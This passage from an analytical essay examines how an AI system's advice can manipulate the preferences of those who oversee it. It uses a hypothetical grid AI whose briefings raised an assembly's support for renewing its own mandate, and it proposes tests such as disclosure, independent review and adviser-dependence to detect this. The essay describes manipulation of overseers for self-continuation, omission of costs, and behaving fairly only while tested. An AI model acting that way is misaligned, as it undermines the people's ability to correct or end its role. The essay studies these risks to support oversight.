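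The studies also don't show how people decide what powers to give a system that advises them. The closest evidence is from Costello and colleagues' first experiment, in which participants trusted generative AI more after the conversation than before, whether the model had argued for or against the conspiracy. The experiment had no group without a persuasive conversation, so something else about taking part could explain the rise. If the conversations did cause it, the grid system's briefings could increase support for its mandate even if they never mentioned it.

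Christman's test of authenticity requires knowing whether people still stand by an attitude after learning how they came to hold it. Costello and colleagues came close to measuring this for beliefs when they told people that the model had misled them and then asked about their beliefs again. For values, the follow-up in Hong Kong measured whether the new moral ratings lasted, but it did not test whether participants would have kept them after learning what the chatbot had set out to do.

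## Which changes of preference are legitimate, and compared with what

Even if the assembly knew exactly how much two years of briefings had changed each member's preferences, it would still have to decide which changes were acceptable. Forbidding the system to change anyone's preferences would also block good changes, like those that come from an argument, an experience or a friend.

Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, part of a series of essays on the "value change problem", argues that such changes are unavoidable. Nobody starts life with a view on everything they will encounter, so people have to form or alter values when they meet something new. A new value may replace an old one, as when a meat-eater decides that animals matter morally, or it may join the old ones or refine them. In Ammann's example of refinement, a woman who thought honesty meant not saying false things later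 decides that it also rules out misleading people with true ones. An assembly member who made that change would probably think worse of the annexes.

One could object that people's deepest values never change. Someone who wants a yellow box because he thinks it contains chocolates will lose interest in it when he learns that it is empty, but he still wants chocolates. If all changes were like this, the assembly would only have to check whether the briefings had given members true beliefs about how to get what they had always wanted. Ammann replies that any change can be explained by positing a deeper value, such as pleasure, but that such an explanation is barely informative. Knowing that a man seeks pleasure doesn't help predict whether he will take up poetry or jazz.

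### Determining and correcting a change

Ammann considers a change legitimate to the degree that the person can determine its course and correct it along the way. A later essay in the series, *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, applies this to recommender systems, whose users play no active part in the change. The platform also makes the change harder to correct by choosing the order in which people see things and by exploiting whatever grabs their attention.

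Ammann's criterion is easier to investigate than Christman's test because it depends on what a person could do while her value was changing, rather than on how she would react to the value's history. The assembly could find out whether members were able to pause the briefings or order them from someone else, without asking anybody to judge their own change in values.

The account implies that AI systems can go wrong in two ways. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* says they should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. In one of Ammann's examples, which involves both errors, an AI assistant has to guess what its user would like to eat. It can guess better by learning her tastes, or by narrowing them until she always asks for a burger and fries. The narrowing changes her tastes without her having any say and keeps her from discovering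 food she might have come to love.

In a comment on the essay about recommender systems, a researcher who works on the problem objects that such systems don't always make people more predictable. Clickbait, for instance, may make them less so. The researcher also thinks the essay puts too much weight on companies' pursuit of profit, since nobody, including a wholly benevolent company, knows how to specify exactly which changes are legitimate. If that is right, putting the grid system under public ownership would not solve the assembly's problem.

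### Friends, vows and firm convictions

Suppose a woman moves to a new town and joins a cycling club. Within a year she disapproves of cars and gets up at five on Sundays. She picked this up from people she liked and never decided to care about any of it. The change looks doubtful by the first half of Ammann's criterion, because she did little to determine it, but fine by the second half, because she could have left the club at any time.

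Leaving does get harder as more of her friends are cyclists. If every such difficulty counted against the change, few friendships could change anyone legitimately. It seems better to count only the obstacles the club puts up to keep people in, such as telling her to drop her old friends. The grid system would fail this version of the test if it had discouraged members from consulting the retired engineers.

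Religious conversion separates the two halves further. A sudden convert may say that the experience seized her and that she did nothing to cause it. Her new faith then does badly on self-determination, however gladly she lives by it, while the faith of someone who converts after years of study does better. But if the studious convert takes lifelong vows, she determines the course of her life by giving up the power to correct it. Calling the vows illegitimate seems disrespectful, yet accepting them as legitimate means allowing people to bind their future selves. The assembly would do something similar if it renewed the mandate for 30 years and gave up its right to overrule the system.

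A change that removes the wish to correct it is the hardest case. The bus driver could ask for the annexes tomorrow, but he no longer sees why he should. If the ability to correct a change only means that he could if he wanted to, he has it, and a system could meet the criterion by making sure that nobody wants to. If the ability also requires some inclination to reconsider, many good changes fail the criterion, because people who have come to think slavery is wrong, for example, seldom wish to reopen the question.

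Weimer's condition that a person must be able to reconsider when new evidence calls for it helps distinguish these cases. An opponent of slavery can listen to a counterargument and explain what is wrong with it. If the driver would ignore even a report that the system had hidden a serious fault, he has lost the ability to reconsider, which the opponent of slavery still has. But this loss can be gradual. The driver could have corrected the change at every stage, though each briefing left him slightly less inclined to.

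### The earlier self and the later self

A person's earlier and later selves can disagree about a change even if she fully controls it. Parfit's Derek wants to be a poet but hates the life once he has it. If an assistant encourages him to become one, the earlier Derek will approve and the later one will object. If we side with the later Derek because he knows what the life is like, as seems natural, we must also side with Bob after his conversion to conspiracy theories, since he knows what his new life is like too.

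L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences shows why the earlier self can't simply decide either. As Ammann summarises it, experiences such as becoming a parent, living in an unfamiliar culture or nearly dying can permanently change people's values in ways they can hardly imagine beforehand. A man without children doesn't know how he would feel as a father, and if he becomes one, he will judge the decision by values that fatherhood gave him.

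Agnes Callard's account of aspiration describes people who want to acquire a value they can only partly grasp. Someone might work at appreciating fine cooking because she suspects there is more to it than she can yet taste. Similarly, a member might ask the grid system to explain why engineers care so much about backup lines because she suspects the lines matter more than she realises. She asks for the change beforehand and, if it goes well, will be glad of it afterwards. AI influence is easiest to defend in cases like this.

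Asking for a change in advance doesn't always settle whether it is legitimate, though. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant has to disobey either her earlier instruction or her current one.

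The same paper shows that the scores people give can't resolve such conflicts on their own. In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but if it does, she becomes energised, is glad of the nudge and wants more. Her scores have the same structure as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the scores can't give both answers. Distinguishing the two cases requires some further fact, such as that Diana signed up for a trainer and Bob never asked for conspiracy theories.

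Developers face a version of this question when the people who rate their systems start answering differently. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses two technical remedies. Developers can give the most recent answers more weight, which suits legitimate changes of mind, or use methods that tolerate noise, which suits random variation. To choose between them, developers have to know why the answers changed.

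*Who's in Charge?* sorts real conversations, so it needed criteria for which changes of values count as distortion. A change does not count if the user reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and felt that the result authentically represented her values. This avoids classifying people as cases of distortion when they have learned something from an AI system. But the last condition depends on how the user feels after the change, and the conversation may have shaped those feelings.

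### The baseline problem

Support for renewal rose from 35 members to 80, but we can't tell from those figures how much of the rise the system caused. Suppose 50 members would have supported renewal if they had received no briefings and had only seen the lights stay on. Suppose also that 65 would have supported it if a panel of rival experts had written the briefings, and 30 if the old control room had written them. Compared with these three cases, the system added 30, 15 or 50 votes respectively.

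Doing nothing is not a neutral baseline, though researchers often compare systems with it. If the system sent no briefings, newspapers and neighbours would shape the members' views instead. Kanwal and Tran think the right baseline depends on the context. For an educational system, it might be what a human tutor would have done. They add that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence, because leaving those preferences as they are would be harmful.

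For the assembly, the panel of rival experts seems the fairest comparison, because the members were entitled to balanced advice. This is a judgement about what the members should have received from the system, and more data would not settle it. Nobody can observe the baseline directly, because the two years happened only once.

### Four formal objectives

The paper that introduced Bob also considers four AI objectives meant to address influence directly. The objectives differ in whose scores count and in what the system may do to the person giving those scores.

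**Natural shift.** The system scores each action by the preferences the person would probably have had at that time without it. In symbols, it maximises the expected value of

Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> *P*(θ<sub>t</sub> = θ | inaction) × *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t+1</sub>).

Suppose that, left alone, a member would have a 70% chance of caring most about human control next year and a 30% chance of caring most about reliability. If she would score a certain kind of briefing at −10 in the first case and +20 in the second, its expected score is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 20 = −1, so the system would not send it. Getting her to care most about reliability would not raise that score, because the weights stay at 70% and 30% whatever the system does.

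This leaves Bob alone and, unlike an objective based on initial preferences, allows for changes that people would have gone through anyway. But it fails Derek, who would have kept dreaming of being a poet without the assistant. The assistant therefore acts on that dream and ignores what he wants once he is a miserable poet. It also fails with clickbait, because a user who saw only ordinary news would have stayed trusting, and trusting users like clickbait. The system therefore keeps showing clickbait to a user who no longer trusts it.

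The commenter on Ammann's essay, who helped develop this idea, concedes that it might block beneficial changes that would not have happened without the AI, but says it guarantees that the system's effect is not arbitrarily bad. Derek's case shows that this guarantee holds only by the standards of the person he would have been, and that the effect can still be arbitrarily bad by his actual standards.

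Under the **constrained** approach, the system may pursue a person's current preferences only if her preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. This protects both Bob and Derek, because the system leaves them alone, but it also forbids the system from helping people improve. If an accurate report on outages would change a member's priorities, the system must withhold the report or cancel its effect. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

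**Privileged.** The developers pick one set of preferences as the correct one and judge everything by it. A well-known proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. This allows for preferences to improve, but nobody has these ideal preferences yet, so someone has to say what they are. If the grid system's developers decided that a well-informed citizen would rank reliability above human control, the system would treat every member who disagreed as mistaken. Even the right choice might not last, because serving a preference can destroy it, as would happen if Derek's ambition were the privileged one.

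**Pareto.** The system may act only if every self the person could become would like the result at least as much as inaction. For a policy π, this means

*EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where *EU*<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total score by the standards of self θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy beats for some self without being worse for another. Because this never adds one self's points to another's, the two Bobs would gain nothing by exaggerating their scores.

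The paper's example of success is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but they all think that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

Such agreement is rare, because every reachable self has a veto. The original Bob objects to any conspiracy content, so the system may not show him any. The tired Diana vetoes the nudge, and the unhappy poet vetoes encouraging Derek. Selves who may never exist also have vetoes. If the briefings could turn a member into someone who distrusts all automation, that possible self can block what the system sends her now. Suppose a member could become any of 20 different selves, and each has an independent 90% chance of preferring a certain briefing to none. The chance that all 20 prefer it is only about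 12%. Real selves are more alike than this assumes, but a system that can change people in more ways will still tend to face more vetoes.

The table shows what each objective recommends. In the clickbait example, serving ordinary news counts as inaction.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shift | Leave him alone | Encourage him to be a poet | Clickbait throughout | Leave her on the couch |
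| Constrained | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave her on the couch |
| Privileged | Leave him alone if the original Bob counts, convert him if the converted one does | Encourage him if his ambition counts, leave him alone if his later unhappiness does | Clickbait if the trusting user counts, news if the disillusioned one does | Nudge her only if her energised self counts |
| Pareto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave her on the couch |

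The Pareto objective can also be too permissive if inaction is bad enough. If the alternative to the system's briefings is no information at all, every possible version of a member might prefer even slanted briefings to none. The option of fair briefings would not necessarily rule out slanted ones, because a member won over by the slant might prefer slanted briefings. The objective therefore depends on the baseline as much as the others do.

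The paper suggests that if no action passes the test, developers might ask whether they should build the system at all. That question is reasonable for a recommender but less helpful for a grid that already depends on an AI system.

### Kanwal and Tran's limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think that avoiding influence is neither possible nor desirable. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, within five constraints on how it may change her:

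1. **Inner coherence.** The system must not cause too much conflict between her short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values.
2. **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judging by the preferences she then has.
3. **Bounded influence.** Her preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
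4. **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences must not be expected to grow.
5. **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The third constraint limits Δ<sub>t</sub>, the distance at time *t* between her expected preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline. The sum of all the Δ<sub>t</sub> must not exceed a budget *B*, and no single Δ<sub>t</sub> may exceed a maximum δ.

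Suppose the operator measures a member's support for automation each month on a 100-point scale, and sets *B* at 120 and δ at 10. If the briefings move her 10 points from the baseline in the first month and she stays there, she uses up the budget in a year. The system would then have to return her to the baseline, even if she had changed her mind for excellent reasons. A lasting change therefore uses more of the budget than a temporary one of the same size, even though sound arguments often produce lasting changes.

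The maximum is meant to control speed, but as written it limits only her distance from the baseline at any moment. She could swing from 10 points below it to 10 points above it in a month. The formula can also miss influence because it uses expected values. If a briefing were equally likely to move her 30 points up or 30 points down, her expected position would not change, and the formula would show no influence. Developers could fix both problems by limiting the change from one month to the next and measuring the whole range of likely outcomes.

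Even with these repairs, the constraint would not depend on why people changed their preferences. It would stop a member from moving 25 points after a weekend with rival experts, but allow a slanted briefing to move her 8 points, which could be enough to decide a close vote.

### Whether final approval can be protected

The second constraint relies on the final self's judgment, so a system can meet it by changing that judgment. In the example of the woman with health problems, if her assistant learns that soothing her worries earns more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well, it will soothe them, and she will end up content with her burgers. Her contentment is real, although her earlier self would have been horrified. Kanwal and Tran mention the option of requiring approval over a longer period. That would catch changes people soon regret, but she may never regret hers.

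Inner coherence does not prevent this, though the other constraints might, since a system has to meet all five. At first the woman wants burgers but also values her health. The assistant can end this conflict by helping her resist the burgers or by talking her out of caring about her health, and the measure of coherence improves either way. An assembly member who is uneasy about automatic rerouting would likewise become more coherent if the briefings removed her unease.

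Epistemic integrity rules out more, including any claim by the assistant that burgers are harmless and the comparison with the old control room's worst winter, which left members with a false belief about blackouts. But Kanwal and Tran apply it only to factual errors, so it permits two years of accurate stories about dialysis patients. Members who never think about the cost of withdrawal have no false belief about it, so whether epistemic integrity covers that omission depends on how error is measured.

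Bounded influence offers the best protection. If the system can't move a person far from who she would have been without it, her approval is more informative than that of someone the system has remade. But the protection depends on how well the baseline and limits are chosen, and Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave both open, along with the measures of distance, coherence and error. They say each choice involves ethical commitments as well as empirical assumptions.

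Empowerment could help too, by keeping engineers available in case the members change their minds. But the duty to keep options open weakens as the system becomes surer of what people want. A system that had narrowed its user's tastes to burgers and fries could be very sure of what the user wants, and so would have less reason to keep other options open. It would be safer to protect some options, such as the assembly's power to end the mandate, however confident the system is.

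Somebody also has to choose the baseline and set the limits. If the operator makes these choices, the operator decides how much its own system may change the people who oversee it. The assembly has a better claim, but it would have to choose before the first briefing, because two years later the system may have changed the members' views about how much influence is too much.

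## Tests of whether an endorsement was manipulated

The grid assembly set no limits on the system's influence before the first briefing, so it can only examine the support for renewal that it has now. The theories of autonomy and manipulation suggest six tests:

1. **Disclosure.** Does the endorsement survive when the person learns what produced it?
2. **Prior authorisation.** Did she agree beforehand to this kind of influence?
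3. **Independent review.** Does she still endorse the decision after going through its history away from the influencer?
4. **Reversibility.** Can she still change course, and at what cost?
5. **Sensitivity to reasons.** Would her endorsement change if the facts did?
6. **Dependence on the adviser.** Would an adviser with the opposite aim have won the opposite endorsement?

A manipulated person could pass any of these tests, and someone who changed her mind for good reasons could fail most of them.

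### Disclosure

An outsider could give members a full account of the briefings, including what the summaries left out and why, and ask them about renewal again a week later. Support should fall if it depended on members not knowing these things. The test therefore detects covert influences, like the single-frame adverts that made cinema-goers want ice cream.

The account has to cover the system's aims and methods, because telling people who wrote a message does little to reduce its influence. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale.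 The labels did not significantly change this effect, although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it.

Fuller disclosure can work much better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 people asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. After its third reply, an interface began showing about half of them which manipulative tactics the chatbot was using and what its goal was. This group's beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 points for the others.

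But everyone in that experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so it doesn't show whether people who get such warnings still listen to honest advice. Another study suggests they may not listen as much. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. A chatbot instructed to stay truthful tried to correct it. When participants first read a strong warning that the chatbot was biased against their party, the correction was 28% less persuasive. So if support for renewal fell after a disclosure, the assembly would also need to know how much a similar disclosure about fair briefings would have lowered it.

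A manipulated person can pass a test that reveals the influence, because learning about an influence doesn't always undo it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports experiments with 2,582 participants in which a writing assistant offered slanted suggestions. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, and warnings before or after the task did not help. Warnings worked better in the medical task in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), where participants followed fewer incorrect suggestions when a warning stressed how often the AI was wrong rather than how often it was right. The results may differ because a medical suggestion can be plainly mistaken in a way that an opinion about the death penalty usually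 can't.

People may also dislike what an influence did and still keep the result. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 2,939 people to write about politics with and without AI help. The writers objected to many of the ways the AI misrepresented them, yet preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about the distortions. Members might similarly resent that costs were left out and still vote for renewal.

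The disclosure also has to be accurate, which is hard to ensure without access to the system. The interface that exposed the manipulative chatbot took its information from the chatbot's own plans. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them. The assembly would therefore need the system's internal records as well as its briefings.

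Developers can apply the same idea in advance by instructing a system to avoid any method that would upset people if they found out about it. This instruction only covers methods the system can recognise in its own behaviour. If training had rewarded shorter summaries, and the system left out the costs as a result, it might have no plan to recognise.

### Prior authorisation

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that telling welcome changes in preference from manipulative ones requires knowing what people want their preferences to be. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually changed his taste would be helping him. People also have preferences about what changes them, and may welcome a course of study but not an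 advertising campaign. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell users how an item is likely to change them and ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers.

To run the test, the assembly would look up what its members agreed to when they commissioned the briefings. If they asked for neutral advice and got two years of advocacy, the system exceeded its permission. If they knowingly asked it to make the case for renewal, they have less to complain about.

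Where no such record exists, evidence of what people generally want is a limited substitute. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analyses how 1,500 people in 75 countries said an AI model should behave. Of these, 265 (18%) opposed its influencing users or being biased, 12 were in favour, and five had mixed or unclear views. Opponents outnumbered supporters 22 to 1, but more than 1,200 respondents did not mention the subject. Nobody asked respondents about it directly, and their answers, which averaged 40 words, reflect whatever came to mind.

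The category also combines two complaints, since a person can object to political bias and still want frank advice. Some respondents wanted a particular kind of influence, such as the AI encouraging users in severe distress to seek help. Others attached conditions to their rules, such as "unless explicitly requested". The survey gives some support to a default against unrequested persuasion, but it can't show what any member of the assembly agreed to.

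A manipulated person can pass this test if the influence also shaped her earlier preferences. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could first change what users want to want, and then change their tastes with apparent permission. An agreement made before the first briefing is therefore better evidence than one made after the briefings began. Vague agreements are also a problem, because a member who agreed to "helpful briefings" did not obviously agree to let them change her priorities.

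Failing the test is weak evidence of manipulation by itself. People don't formally consent before a friend talks them out of a prejudice, and they might well have refused if asked.

### Independent review

A review takes longer than a disclosure and relies less on one person's account of what happened. The members would stop receiving briefings for a month. They would get the whole archive, including the annexes, and help from engineers who disagree with one another about renewal. Then they would vote again in secret. In practice, this approximates the undistorted reflection that Christman's conditions require.

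The review should cover the briefings as a series. Xu and colleagues point out that a warm reply and a cool, practical one can do the same harm if a chatbot offers them without limit, so inspecting the tone of each reply would miss the harm. In the assembly, a clerk could count how often each consideration came first. If all 24 monthly briefings opened with the dialysis patient and none with the engineers' power to overrule, the count would show members a pattern they could not have seen in any single briefing.

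People's actions are worth recording along with their statements. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures whether participants changed sides on a public policy and whether they signed a petition or donated money. The assembly could note which members asked for a second opinion or opened the annexes after someone pointed them out.

Persuasion fades with time, even when the arguments are good, so a fall in support after the month would be hard to interpret without a comparison group. Some members could take the same break without studying the archive. If support fell by 5 points among them and by 25 among those who studied it, the archive probably accounts for about 20 points of the fall.

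A member whose standards have been changed by the briefings may, like Beth, find nothing wrong with them. The archive may also be incomplete if the system decided what to keep. The reviewers can also start to influence members. Xu and colleagues use the term pathogenic vulnerability for weakness that a protective measure creates or worsens. A member who hears for a month that a machine has duped her might stop trusting her own judgement and adopt the reviewers'.

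### Reversibility

The assembly can run most of this test without looking into the members' minds. It can ask how much notice it must give to end the mandate, who would run the grid the next day, and what the change would cost. It could also hold a drill in which engineers run one district for a weekend. Suppose that ending the mandate would have cost €2 million when the briefings began and would cost €40 million now. If most of the increase came from the system's advice not to replace retiring engineers, the members have a reason to distrust its advice on renewal.

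The test identifies arrangements that have trapped people and draws attention to preferences that, like the fox's, may have adapted to the trap. It also has a psychological side, since a member who refuses to read any critical report may be unable to reconsider, even if they could leave without penalty.

Whether people can reverse a decision is fairly weak evidence of how they came to endorse it. A system that has thoroughly won people over can pass this test easily by keeping every option open, since nobody will use those options. Some people who were not manipulated will fail it, because decisions such as becoming a parent or a monk are hard to reverse. The test is mainly useful for estimating how much damage a mistake would do, including a mistake that the other tests missed.

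### Sensitivity to reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Gorin's definition of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". If the members' support tracks reasons, it should fall when the reasons get worse.

One member, such as the bus driver, can test his own support by writing down, before the next outage figures come out, what result would make him vote against renewal. If the figures are that bad and he finds an excuse for them, his support depends on something other than the record. For a larger group, researchers can show different people different records and compare their votes.

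This test detects loyalty that no evidence could change. But a person may respond well to the facts she sees even though someone else chooses them. If the briefings have taught the driver to care only about blackouts, he will respond to the blackout figures and never consider the cost of ending the mandate.

True claims can also mislead people. In the most accurate quarter of conversations in each of Costello and colleagues' first three experiments, chatbots that argued for a conspiracy theory still raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points. These participants were responding to mostly accurate evidence, but their beliefs became less accurate.

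### Dependence on the adviser

Costello and colleagues' first experiment is also an example of the last test, because the researchers randomly assigned which side the chatbot took. People's belief in the theory differed by nearly 26 points depending on that side. For the assembly, researchers could brief one group of citizens using a system that favours renewal and another using a system that opposes it.

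The test detects endorsements that would go to whichever adviser writes the briefings. But a large difference between the audiences' conclusions does not prove that either adviser manipulated anyone, because two honest advocates could also lead people to opposite conclusions on a close question with good arguments on both sides.

Manipulated people can pass this test if both advisers share the same slant. If neither mentions the engineers' power to overrule the system, changing the adviser's aim will not expose the omission. Manipulated people can also pass if the opposing adviser argues its side poorly. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to argue for conspiracy theories, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Beliefs moved the same way whichever side the adviser was told to take, so someone who looked only at beliefs might conclude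 that people were thinking for themselves. Researchers therefore have to check that each adviser argued its assigned side.

### An invented trial

Sensitivity to reasons and dependence on the adviser are most informative when measured together. Researchers could recruit 400 citizens who have never read the briefings and divide them at random into four groups of 100. Two groups would read about a grid system with a good record, and two about a system with a bad record. Within each pair, one group's adviser would try to win support for renewal and the other's would try to prevent it. The invented figures in the table show two ways the trial could turn out.

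| | Support if the record matters most | Support if the adviser matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Good record, adviser for renewal | 80% | 80% |
| Good record, adviser against renewal | 70% | 25% |
| Bad record, adviser for renewal | 30% | 75% |
| Bad record, adviser against renewal | 20% | 20% |
| **Effect of the record** | **50 points** | **5 points** |
| **Effect of the adviser** | **10 points** | **55 points** |

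The effect of the record is the average support with a good record minus the average with a bad one. In the left-hand column, that is (80 + 70)/2 − (30 + 20)/2 = 50. The effect of the adviser is the average support with an adviser for renewal minus the average with one against it, or (80 + 30)/2 − (70 + 20)/2 = 10. With groups of this size, chance could easily move any of these effects by about 8 points, so the 5-point effect of the record in the right-hand column could be due to chance.

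The top row is the same in both columns and resembles the assembly's situation, with a good record, an adviser that favours renewal and 80% support. The assembly can't tell from its vote which column it is in.

If the vote is in the left-hand column, it is fairly good evidence for renewal. A hostile adviser would have reduced support by 10 points but left a majority, and a bad record would have defeated renewal whatever the adviser wanted. In the right-hand column, a hostile adviser would have cut support to 25%, while the favourable one would have won 75% support for a system with a bad record. The vote then mainly reflects who wrote the briefings. Renewal could still be the right decision, since the record is good, but the members' approval would add very little to the case for it.

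Averages can hide the most worrying pattern. Suppose support in the four groups, from top to bottom, were 80, 75, 75 and 20%. The record and the adviser would each have an average effect of 30 points, which seems balanced. But the adviser would raise support by only 5 points when the record was good and by 55 when it was bad. People would judge soundly while the system performed well, but the system could persuade many of them to support it when it performed badly.

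### What the tests can't settle

A group result does not show which individuals an adviser swayed. In the left-hand column, support with a good record is 80% under one adviser and 70% under the other. This difference could mean that 10 people in every 100 followed the adviser's lead and nobody reacted against it, or that 30 followed and 20 reacted against it. The share who followed could be anywhere from 10 to 30%, and the table does not show whether the nurse or the driver was among them. People differ greatly in how easily they are swayed. Costello and colleagues estimate that the chatbot's side made a difference of 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of their participants and 39.1 for the most movable.

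The trial also had participants read for only an afternoon, whereas the members have read briefings for two years. The trial may therefore underestimate how much the briefings affected the members.

Researchers can't test answers to pure questions of value by varying a fact. They can change the number of blackouts in a record, but not whether human control is worth an extra hour of outages a year. They could ask whether members would accept two extra hours, or ten. That would show whether a member's answers are consistent, but not whether the way she weighs control against reliability is her own. For such questions the assembly has to rely on the other tests, including the test of what an opposing adviser could have persuaded her to accept.

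A system may also recognise that someone is testing it and write fair briefings until the test is over. Testers could prevent this by using briefings it has already sent, at least for the side that favours renewal. The briefings against renewal would have to be new, and a system with a stake in the result should not write them.

Finally, the tests can conflict. Suppose a member never agreed to let the briefings change her priorities, but she stands by her new ones after a month with the archive and would drop them if the record got worse. She fails the test of prior authorisation but passes those of review and reasons. Another member asked to be persuaded, was, and now ignores every unfavourable figure. Counting how many tests each member passes would be a poor comparison, because the tests address different complaints. The first member may have a grievance against the system, but her vote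 is still good evidence of what she wants. The second can't complain about consent, but her vote is weak evidence of whether renewal is wise.

### The burden of proof

Because no test is conclusive, it matters who bears the burden of proof. Members of the assembly should not have to prove that their views were not manipulated. Hardly anyone could do so, and if those who failed lost their votes, a power meant to protect the assembly could be used to disqualify almost everyone in it.

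The burden of proof should fall on the stronger party, here the operator, as in the law of undue influence. If the operator can't show that the endorsement was sound, the members keep their votes and the operator gets a weaker mandate.

How much the operator must show should depend on what could go wrong. Let *p* be the probability that manipulation decided the vote, *H* the harm of relying on a manipulated vote, and *C* the cost of setting aside a genuine one. Relying on the vote is the better choice if *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that *p* must be below

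*C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose that setting aside a genuine vote does 2 units of harm, mostly through delay and the need for a second vote. If the mandate lasts a year and the assembly can overrule the system throughout, relying on a manipulated vote might also do 2 units of harm. The operator can then rely on the vote if the probability of manipulation is below 50%. If the mandate lasts 30 years and nobody can overrule the system, the harm might be 38 units, and the probability of manipulation must be below 2/40, or 5%. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but a permanent decision clearly needs much stronger evidence that the vote was genuine, because no later vote can correct it.

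A fair disclosure and a second vote might be enough for a one-year renewal. For ten years, the operator could reasonably have to pay for an independent review and a trial like the invented one, run by people the assembly chooses. An irrevocable mandate would leave the assembly unable to act if the tests had missed something, however good the results were. The assembly would usually do better to offer a shorter term, which would also leave it with less to lose by rejecting the longer one.

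Opponents of renewal could abuse a rising standard by always demanding one more test, so the assembly should fix the tests and pass marks before anyone sees a result. It should apply the same tests and pass marks to votes for withdrawal, because a rival supplier can manipulate people too, and dismantling the system might be as hard to undo as a 30-year mandate.

Testing takes time, and the grid has to run meanwhile. A short extension on the existing terms would cover the testing period, as long as it ends automatically and someone other than the system writes the briefings until then.
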